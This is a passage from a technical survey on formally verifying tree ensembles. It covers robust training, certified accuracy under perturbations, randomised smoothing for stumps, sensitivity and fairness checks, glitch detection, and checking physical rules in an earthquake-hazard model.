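For a shared budget, Calzavara and colleagues use the same kind of knapsack table as Wang and colleagues' method for stumps, but they add one tree at a time instead of one feature and choose at most one leaf from each tree. Under ℓ0 the units of budget are whole features, so the table stays small. Under ℓ1 each extra decimal digit of precision makes the table ten times as wide. This makes the algorithm pseudo-polynomial, meaning its running time grows with the size of the numbers and not just with their number of digits. If exact steps would be too fine, rounding in the attacker's favour keeps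 the certificates sound, as it does for stumps.

### Training a large-spread ensemble

Selecting suitable trees from an ordinary random forest does not work. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* proves that finding a large-spread subset of a given size is NP-hard. In the paper's preliminary tests, any two trees from a forest violated the large-spread condition, apparently because they split the same important features at the same points.

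The paper's training method therefore also changes the trees. It grows more trees than it needs and repeatedly adds the one with the fewest conflicting features. It then pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts and drops the tree if conflicts remain after a set number of rounds.

Calzavara and colleagues instead modified LightGBM, a popular library for boosted trees, so that once a tree has used a threshold, later trees can't use any threshold too close to it. Training may stop early because no thresholds are left, but each new tree can correct errors that the restriction caused in earlier ones.

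### What the restriction costs

A model with fewer thresholds to choose from might be less accurate. The table compares ensembles of 101 trees on two-class problems under ℓ∞. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. A range means that Silva, the verifier for the ordinary forests, ran out of time on some inputs.

| Data, ε | Ordinary forest | Large-spread forest | Large-spread boosted |
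|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, twos against sixes, 0.015 | 99%, 62–72% | 99%, 94% | 99%, 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts against dresses, 0.015 | 96%, 50–52% | 92%, 89% | 97%, 88% |
| Web spam, 0.0006 | 94%, 81% | 85%, 82% | 97%, 96% |
| REWEMA (malware), 0.015 | 98%, 78% | 88%, 88% | not tested |

The objection holds for the forests. On web spam, the restriction lowers clean accuracy by nine points and raises certified accuracy by one. Boosting removes most of the loss. On all three datasets that Calzavara and colleagues tested, the large-spread LightGBM models were as accurate as the best unrestricted ones under ℓ∞, and at most three points less accurate under ℓ0 and ℓ1. They were not always more robust, though. On Fashion-MNIST at an ℓ1 distance of 0.15, the large-spread model was robust on 66% of inputs and the unrestricted one on 72%.

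These perturbations are small, and the restriction becomes much tighter as ε grows. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1, up to 34 trees can split it at ε = 0.015, but only two can at ε = 0.3. The ℓ∞ experiments stop at ε = 0.03, so they don't measure how much accuracy a large-spread ensemble would lose at the larger perturbations common in other work on MNIST.

The savings in verification time can be very large. For the forests on MNIST at ε = 0.015, the specialised verifier needed 129 seconds for the whole test set. Silva needed 22,220 seconds on the ordinary forest and still left 168 images undecided, with a limit of two minutes per image. For boosted ensembles, Calzavara and colleagues timed the first 500 test inputs, using ordinary models of the same size for the general verifiers:

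| Data, distance | General verifier | Large-spread verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 3,448 s (Silva) | 4 s |
| Web spam, ℓ∞ 0.0008 | 2,142 s (Silva) | 4 s |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.01 | 1 s (Silva) | 13 s |
| Web spam, three features changed | 902 s (MILP) | 2 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, ℓ1 0.05 | 74 s (MILP) | 8 s |

The two columns differ in both model and verifier, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes to the difference in results. Silva starts with the tree-wise bound, so it should also quickly verify robust inputs to large-spread boosted ensembles.

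Calzavara and colleagues also tested their method on Twitter spam, where an attacker can change some features much more cheaply than others. Among other properties, they checked that setting a single cheap feature to any value never moves the model's score by more than a fixed amount. This held for all 4,000 test accounts and all 63,401 test links, and the checks took 3 and 12 seconds respectively. The large-spread models were at most two points less accurate than unrestricted ones.

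### Training against the certified bound

The large-spread condition keeps different trees' thresholds away from each other but not from the data. A threshold close to many training examples is easy to cross, even if it is far from every other tree's thresholds. Andriushchenko and Hein address this by training on the certified bound.

Ordinary boosting chooses each new tree to reduce a loss such as exp(−margin), summed over the training examples. Andriushchenko and Hein replace each example's loss with the highest loss anywhere in its perturbation set. The loss is highest where the margin is lowest, so computing it requires finding the lowest margin, which is the verification problem. For stumps under ℓ∞, they compute this highest loss exactly. For deeper trees, they use the tree-wise bound, which gives an upper bound on it.

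To choose a split, the method tries many thresholds for each feature. Examples more than ε from a threshold stay on their own side, and the method counts each of the others in whichever leaf gives it the higher loss. The total loss is then a convex function of the two leaf values, so a simple search finds the best ones. The method keeps the feature and threshold with the lowest total loss.

Suppose there are ten positive and ten negative examples and ε is 0.1. Feature 1 is 0.55 for every positive example and 0.45 for every negative one. Feature 2 is 0.8 for nine of the positives and 0.2 for everything else. With a threshold of 0.5 and leaf values of 1 and −1, the losses are:

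| Split | Ordinary loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 20 × e⁻¹ = 7.4 | 20 × e = 54.4 |
| Feature 2 | 19 × e⁻¹ + e = 9.7 | 9.7 |

With these leaf values, ordinary training splits on feature 1, which separates the classes perfectly but lets an attacker push every example across the threshold. Robust training instead splits on feature 2, which misclassifies one example but still classifies the other 19 correctly under attack.

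The robust loss for a feature can only change at thresholds exactly ε from a training example, so n examples give at most 2n candidates. Evaluating all of them takes time proportional to n², compared with n log n for XGBoost, a standard library. After growing a tree, the method prunes it so that adding it to the ensemble always lowers the bound on the total training loss.

The table compares boosted trees of depth 4 under ℓ∞ perturbations. The middle column shows results for an earlier robust training method by Chen and colleagues, which only approximates the worst case at each split. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then the exact robust accuracy from MILP.

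| Data, ε | Ordinary training | Approximate worst case | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 99.3%, 19.0% | 99.3%, 86.9% | 99.3%, 93.4% |
| MNIST, twos against sixes, 0.3 | 99.6%, 10.4% | 99.5%, 93.1% | 99.3%, 96.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, sandals against sneakers, 0.1 | 98.3%, 0.2% | 96.9%, 86.8% | 96.4%, 92.0% |
| Speed limit signs, 30 against 70, 8/255 | 85.8%, 68.6% | 88.5%, 71.2% | 86.2%, 79.1% |
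| Diabetes, 0.05 | 77.3%, 44.8% | 77.9%, 59.7% | 72.7%, 64.3% |

Clean accuracy falls most on diabetes, by 4.6 points. It barely changes on MNIST, although ε is ten times the largest value in the large-spread tests.

Training on the bound also makes the bound tight. For the ordinary MNIST model, the tree-wise bound certifies none of the images, although 10.4% are robust. For the robust model, it certifies 95.9% of the images, and 96.2% are robust. A solver could therefore certify very few additional images, and it is orders of magnitude slower than the tree-wise bound. Nearly all of the robust model's thresholds lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1, so a change of 0.3 rarely crosses a threshold.

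For stumps, training with the bound instead of the exact minimum loses little accuracy. On the same MNIST task, both versions reached 97.0% clean accuracy, and robust accuracy was 90.9% with the bound and 90.8% with the exact minimum. Across the datasets, training with the bound took about a quarter of the time.

With all ten MNIST digits at ε = 0.3, the robust trees reached 97.3% clean and 87.5% certified accuracy, compared with 98.3% and 92.0% for the interval-trained network of Gowal and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the trees reached 41.5% clean and 25.3% certified accuracy, compared with 49.5% and 32.0% for the network. This gap is surprisingly small, because trees that compare one pixel at a time are a poor fit for photographs. Andriushchenko and Hein take it as a sign that the networks lose a lot of accuracy in exchange for their certificates.

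### The price of robust training

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* measured how long this method takes to train on six tabular datasets and compared the method with several others, including Groot, which accounts for an attacker when it scores each split of a forest. The table gives median clean accuracy, robust accuracy and training time for four of the datasets under ℓ∞.

| Data, ε | Ordinary forest | Groot forest | Andriushchenko and Hein |
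|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud, 0.00015 | 77%, 10%, 0.3 s | 77%, 76%, 2.5 s | 78%, 78%, 2,823 s |
| Malware, 0.007 | 58%, 41%, 0.6 s | 59%, 58%, 3.2 s | 60%, 60%, 442 s |
| Ionosphere (radar), 0.04 | 92%, 83%, 0.2 s | 94%, 92%, 0.5 s | 92%, 90%, 36 s |
| Adult (income), 0.0033 | 85%, 84%, 0.3 s | 85%, 84%, 0.6 s | 85%, 85%, 287 s |

Neither robust method lost clean accuracy on these four datasets. Andriushchenko and Hein's method was the most robust on three of them, but it beat Groot by at most two points and took roughly 70 to 1,100 times as long to train. On Adult, the robust methods had little room to improve because tuning an ordinary forest's settings already made it almost fully robust at this distance.

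Its ensembles were often faster to verify than the forests, but this rarely made up for their slower training. Both times matter when tuning a model's settings, because each candidate must be trained and verified. The accuracy figures can also mislead, because a model can look robust by nearly always predicting the most common class. According to the paper, ordinary boosted trees may have done this on the fraud data.

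### Averaging over noise without sampling

Randomised smoothing certifies a vote over randomly changed copies of an input, and normally estimates that vote by sampling. Horváth, Müller and colleagues compute it exactly in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022).

Let p be the probability that the ensemble classifies a noisy copy of the input correctly. If the noise in each feature is uniform between −λ and λ, shifting the input by an ℓ1 distance of d changes p by at most d/(2λ). The correct class therefore keeps its majority for any d below 2λ(p − ½). With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, it keeps its majority for any shift with an ℓ2 distance below σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For p = 0.9, this distance is 1.28σ.

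Sampling also limits the radius, which an exact calculation avoids. With 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote proves only that p is at least 0.99993, so the radius can be at most 3.8σ.

The calculation groups the stumps into one step function per feature, as exact verification under ℓ∞ does. The noise is independent across features, so the features' contributions are independent too. Dynamic programming then adds one feature's contribution at a time and stores the probability of each possible total.

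Suppose two features both have the value 0.5 and the noise is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. Feature 1 contributes 1 if its value is above 0.2 and 0 otherwise. Feature 2 contributes 0 for values up to 0.1, 1 for values above 0.1 and up to 0.6, and 2 for values above 0.6. The correct class wins if the total is at least 2.

- Feature 1 contributes 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8.
- Feature 2 contributes 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4.
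- The total is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.02, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.32.

So p is 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.8, and the certified ℓ1 radius is 2 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.3. With hundreds of features, the number of combinations would be enormous, so Horváth and colleagues round the leaf values to a grid, typically of 100 steps. Many combinations then share the same total, which keeps the table small. The certificate is exact for the rounded ensemble.

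The stumps also have to classify noisy inputs, so training weights each example by the probability that noise puts it on each side of a split. On the breast cancer data with σ = 1, stumps trained this way classified every test input correctly after smoothing, while those trained on clean data classified only 26.3% correctly.

The table compares smoothed stumps with those of Wang and colleagues, who bound the worst case directly. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

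| Data, distance | Wang and colleagues | Smoothed stumps |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, twos against sixes, ℓ1 1.0 | 92.3%, 66.5% | 96.6%, 94.1% |
| MNIST, twos against sixes, ℓ2 0.8 | 86.3%, 23.0% | 96.3%, 89.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, shoes, ℓ2 0.4 | 75.5%, 51.5% | 91.0%, 84.5% |
| Breast cancer, ℓ1 1.0 | 98.5%, 64.2% | 100%, 83.9% |
| Diabetes, ℓ1 0.05 | 72.7%, 68.2% | 77.9%, 72.1% |

Stumps with ordinary training reach 96.0% clean accuracy on the MNIST task and 95.0% on the shoe task, so smoothing lowers accuracy by four percentage points on the shoe task and does not lower it on MNIST. Certifying about 2,000 MNIST images with over 500 stumps took 1.2 seconds in total.

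As with all smoothing, the guarantee covers only the vote, but this matters less here because the exact vote takes under a millisecond to compute and can replace the original prediction. More seriously, the method doesn't extend to ensembles of deeper trees, because trees that split on the same feature don't contribute independently, and grouping them by feature doesn't help when a single tree uses several features.

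### Numerical and categorical features together

Adding noise makes little sense for a categorical feature such as a person's occupation, so Horváth and colleagues adapt Wang and colleagues' ℓ0 method for these features instead. If an attacker may change k of them, they subtract the k largest drops those changes could cause from every total, then calculate p and the radius as before.

Suppose the example also has a categorical feature that currently adds 1 to the total and could add as little as 0, while the correct class still needs 2. If the category stays the same, the two numerical features need to add only 1, so p is 0.98 and the radius is 0.48. If the category may change, they need to add 2, and the radius is 0.3 as before. The certificate then covers any category combined with any numerical change smaller than 0.3.

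Horváth and colleagues tested this on census data (Adult) and credit data, and reported balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies on the two classes. The last four columns give certified accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5.

| Data | Clean, numerical only | Clean, both types | Numerical only | Both, no category changed | Both, one changed | Both, two changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 74.9% | 77.5% | 42.4% | 68.1% | 53.9% | 37.5% |
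| Credit | 56.1% | 74.1% | 33.3% | 67.3% | 41.7% | 23.8% |

Categorical features make the models more accurate and much more robust to numerical changes, but they also let an attacker change categories. A model that always predicts the same class has a balanced certified accuracy of 50% at any distance. The credit model falls below 50% once an attacker can change one category, and the Adult model does once an attacker can change two.

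## Robustness over all inputs of a tree ensemble

A certificate covers the area around one input, and certified accuracy measures how often such certificates exist on a test set. Neither can rule out a failure at an input that the test set doesn't contain. A bank, for example, may want to know whether its model could ever approve one loan applicant and reject another who differs only in age. The verifier has to search over pairs of inputs, neither of which is given in advance, so it can't discard leaves far from a known input. A related approach, by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, identifies regions of the input space where no allowed change can alter the prediction, regardless of the test data.

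### Why a global requirement needs a gap in confidence

The obvious global version of robustness requires a model to give the same class to any two inputs within ε of each other. If the features vary continuously, only a model that always predicts the same class can meet this requirement, because moving between inputs of different classes in steps shorter than ε must include a step where the class changes. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a university that admits students above a cut-off grade. The university intends applicants on either side of the cut-off to have different outcomes, even if their grades are almost equal.

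*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) fixes the requirement by applying it only to confident predictions. A model should be unsure near its decision boundary, so a change of class there doesn't count as a failure. If the required confidence is 0.9, an input that the model classifies with probability 0.95 must have the same class as all nearby inputs, but the class may change near an input classified with probability 0.6. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* applies the requirement only when the model is confident on both inputs, so it allows a change of class from a confident prediction to an unsure one. The guarantee holds trivially, though, if the model never reaches the required confidence.

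The repair suits neural networks better than trees, because a tree ensemble's output can jump between opposite confident predictions. A stump with scores of 3 and −3 gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, so inputs on either side of its threshold still violate the requirement. An ensemble can meet the requirement by changing in stages, for example from 0.95 to 0.65, 0.35 and 0.05, with each stage wider than ε.

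### Sensitivity to chosen features

*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal et al., 2025) studies pairs of inputs that differ only in a chosen set of features. An ensemble is sensitive to these features if, for some such pair, it gives one input a positive-class probability of at least 0.5 + p and the other at most 0.5 − p. The chosen features may change by any amount, although later work also limits the size of the change.

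In their example, a two-tree ensemble recommends television shows. Raising one feature from 14 to 17 moves the score from −1.1 to 0.7 and the probability from 0.25 to 0.67. Raising another from 6 to 8 moves the score from 10.1 to −9.9, which changes the recommendation from an almost certain yes to an almost certain no. With p = 0.2, only the second pair of inputs counts as a violation of robustness.

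If the chosen features are protected attributes such as sex or race, a proof that the model is not sensitive to them is also a fairness guarantee, but a narrow one. The model may still rely on a feature that correlates with race, such as postcode.

Ahmad and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete even for a single chosen feature and trees of depth 3. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, proved that it remains NP-hard for stumps. They start from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a target. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11, each number gets a stump that adds either the number or zero, depending on its own yes-or-no feature. One more stump adds −11.5 or −10.5, depending on another yes-or-no feature, the switch. If the chosen numbers add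 up to 11, flipping the switch moves the score from −0.5 to 0.5 and changes the class. For any other total, the score keeps its sign. The ensemble is therefore sensitive to the switch exactly when the subset-sum problem has a solution.

By contrast, verifying robustness around one input takes only T log T time for T stumps under ℓ∞. However, subset sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits, so for stumps whose leaf values lie on a coarse grid, a table of reachable totals would quickly show whether the ensemble is sensitive to a single feature.

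### Two copies of the model in one formula

SensPB, the tool from Ahmad and colleagues, uses pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are arithmetic constraints on 0/1 variables. As in the MILP encoding, the variables record which thresholds an input passes and which leaves it reaches, but SensPB needs a separate set of variables for each of the two inputs. The two sets must agree on every threshold of the features that must stay fixed, and one input's total score must be high and the other's low.

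The solver needs whole numbers, so SensPB multiplies the leaf values by a precision factor and rounds them. It rounds in favour of finding a counterexample, so a "not sensitive" answer is still a proof. However, a reported pair may fall short of the required gap. In the experiments, the factor was ten times the number of trees, which limits the error in each score to about 0.1. With p = 0.15, one score in the pair should be at least 0.62 and the other at most −0.62, but a reported pair may reach only about ±0.52.

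The table gives average times for checking one feature, with a limit of one hour.

| Data | Trees, depth | SensPB | SMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20, 5 | 5.8 s | 57.2 s |
| RNA sequences | 80, 4 | 8.3 s | 106 s |
| Synthetic | 200, 6 | 16.5 s | timed out |
| IJCNN (competition data) | 60, 8 | 331 s | timed out |
| HIGGS | 100, 8 | 1,188 s | timed out |

SensPB also timed out on some features of the last two models. Ahmad and colleagues also compared SensPB with Veritas, which took 346 seconds on the RNA model and found no pair for HIGGS within an hour. But they asked Veritas for the largest difference between two outputs, which is harder than deciding whether the difference can exceed a set gap.

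### Counterexamples that resemble the data

A solver can return inputs that would never occur. For an MNIST ensemble, Varshney and colleagues show a pair of meaningless blobs that the model classifies as a three and an eight. They also show a more useful pair, in which changing 20 pixels of a recognisable three makes the model confidently classify it as an eight.

They use two methods to find pairs of the second kind. One scores each input by multiplying together the shares of the training data that have each of its feature values, then looks for the pair with the highest score. This treats the features as independent. If 20% of people are under 25 and 30% have worked for over 20 years, the method estimates that 6% fit both descriptions.

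The other method removes empty regions from the search. An SMT solver finds boxes, defined by limits on up to three features, that contain no training data. For example, one box would cover everyone under 25 with over 20 years of work experience. MILP then searches for a pair outside these boxes. If it finds none, the proof covers only inputs outside the boxes, and a future input could still fall inside one.

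The table shows the average ℓ2 distance, ignoring the chosen features, from the training data to the nearest point of the region that contains the counterexample.

| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.57 |
| Empty boxes removed | 0.31 |
| Common values preferred | 0.26 |
| Both | 0.17 |

The tool SViM extends the MILP encoding for robustness with a second copy of the input. Most leaves have no chosen feature on their path, so if one input reaches such a leaf, the other must too. SViM adds this as an explicit constraint and requires the remaining leaves to produce the whole difference in score. These constraints do not change the set of solutions, but they help the solver find one faster. On binary classifiers, SViM was on average about 8 times as fast as the plain encoding and 5 times as fast as SensPB. It had no timeouts with a one-hour limit, compared with 153 and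 205 for the other two. It also handles more than two classes.

The abstract reports ensembles of "up to 800 trees of depth 8", but no ensemble in the experiments had both. The ensembles with 800 trees had a maximum depth of 5 or 6, and those of depth 8 had only 60 trees.

### Measuring how much of the input space is sensitive

In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count counterexamples, since a single one may be a rare exception or one of millions. The thresholds in the ensemble divide the input space into cells with constant output. A cell is sensitive if moving the chosen features across at most d thresholds, with all other features fixed, changes the model's output by more than a set gap, even if the predicted class stays the same.

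In their example, the first feature has thresholds at 3 and 4 and the second has thresholds at 2 and 3, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 cells. When the second feature is below 2, moving the first from below 3 to between 3 and 4 changes the output from 70 to −15. With a required gap of 80 and d = 1, only these two cells are sensitive.

A program can count the cells using algebraic decision diagrams, which are graphs that test yes-or-no variables in a fixed order, merge identical parts and end in numbers. It can add two diagrams directly, so it can build one for the whole ensemble, subtract a copy in which the chosen features have changed, and count the cells where the difference exceeds the gap. For large ensembles, the combined diagram does not fit in memory.

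XCount, a tool by Naik and colleagues, splits the problem into subproblems. Each one fixes the chosen features of both inputs, which makes many branches unreachable. XCount also subtracts the two versions of each tree before summing the results, so any tree that does not use the chosen features cancels to zero.

A cell can be sensitive to several neighbours and so appear in more than one subproblem, which means that adding up the subproblems' counts could count it more than once. XCount avoids this by keeping a random sample of cells. For each subproblem, it first deletes any of the subproblem's cells that are already in the sample, then samples from all of the subproblem's cells at the current rate. If the sample grows too large, XCount discards about half of it and halves the rate. At the end, it divides the sample size by the rate to estimate the total. For example, 5,000 cells at a rate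 of 1/1,024 give an estimate of 5.12 million. The user chooses the maximum error and the minimum probability of staying within it, which were 10% and 90% in the experiments.

XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 test cases within 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. The best general-purpose counter solved 721, and a single diagram for the whole ensemble solved 153. XCount solved fewer than half the cases with more than 400 thresholds, and the largest models had over 4,000 thresholds.

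Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require sensitivity on at most 1% of the input space. But the count weights all cells equally, regardless of size. If both features in their example range from 0 to 100, the two sensitive cells are 22% of all cells but cover 0.08% of the area.

*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring the size of the boxes. Its tool, BoxQTE, calculates the share of confident inputs that keep their class when protected attributes change freely and the others change slightly. An SMT solver lists pairs of boxes that contain violations, and the tool can give lower and upper bounds on the share at any time. Suppose 20% of the input space is known to be low-confidence, and BoxQTE has checked another 60%, finding violations in 6% of the space. The remaining 20% could be all unfair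 or all fair, so the share lies between 54/80 = 67.5% and 74/80 = 92.5%. The tests used ensembles of 50 trees of depth 3. A large box may still contain hardly any real people, so its size does not measure how frequently such inputs occur.

### Glitches

An output that rises and then falls again within a small range of inputs is harder to justify than a single jump. Chandra and colleagues call such a rise and fall a glitch. A university's admissions rule has a glitch if it rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts an otherwise identical one with 8.65. An ordinary cut-off has no glitch because the decision changes only once as grades rise.

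A glitch consists of three inputs that differ only in one feature, where the output at the middle input is higher or lower than at both others. Its magnitude is the smaller of the two jumps in output divided by the distance between the outer inputs. For example, a tree has a glitch if it outputs −2 when a feature is above 0.4 and at most 0.6, and +1 otherwise. Both jumps have size 3 and the outer inputs must be slightly more than 0.2 apart, so the magnitude is just under 15. As in this example, one tree is enough to produce a glitch if it splits twice on the same feature, although Chandra and colleagues state that a glitch always involves thresholds from two different trees.

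Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. The tool Vikriti searches for glitches with MILP, using three copies of the input. For one web spam model, it found glitches in 98 of 99 features, taking an average of 393 seconds per feature. An SMT solver timed out on all 99. The minimum magnitude was only 0.001, so some of these glitches may be tiny.

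In a model that predicts whether a breast lump is malignant, the predicted risk dropped sharply and then rose again as one measure of cell deformity increased. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

Ordinary robustness violations are a poor guide to such anomalies. Chandra and colleagues found 392 violations around test inputs for one diabetes model, but in 389 of them the nearby training data also contained both classes, so a boundary was to be expected. They found 23 glitches in the same model. They did not check the glitches against the training data in the same way, and at least one glitch they plot for another model follows the training data, so a glitch warrants a closer look but does not prove an error.

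### Physical rules in an earthquake model

Verification over all inputs can also check expert knowledge. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* applies it to models that predict where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, with four features: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest free face (such as a riverbank), slope and strength of shaking. The study checks four rules:

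- **Groundwater:** if the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres, the model must not predict spreading.
- **Shaking:** stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk.
- **Distance:** the model must not predict spreading more than 2.5 km from a free face if shaking is below 0.35 g.
- **Flat ground:** the distance rule must hold at least where the ground is almost flat.

The study compares XGBoost with explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which sum functions of one or two features each. Monotone constraints force the prediction to move in only one direction as a feature increases.

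| Model | Groundwater | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | violated | violated | violated | violated | 82.5% |
| XGBoost, monotone | violated | proved | violated | violated | 69.3% |
| EBM | violated | violated | violated | violated | 80.1% |
| EBM, monotone in shaking | violated | proved | violated | violated | 70.5% |
| EBM, monotone in all features | violated | proved | proved | proved | 67.2% |

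The last model breaks the groundwater rule only narrowly, predicting a probability of 50.3% at a depth of 5.003 metres. Monotone constraints fix the direction of an effect but not its level, so they cannot guarantee that the prediction falls below 50% at a given depth.

The loss of accuracy is large, given that a model that always predicts "no" would be right on the 58% of sites that did not spread. But not every rule has to reduce accuracy this much. Only four training sites meet the conditions of the distance rule, and none of them spread. Overriding the model's prediction in that region would satisfy both the distance and flat-ground rules without adding an error on any training site. The shaking rule can't be satisfied this way because it applies to every site, and enforcing it alone lowered the EBM's accuracy by almost ten points.
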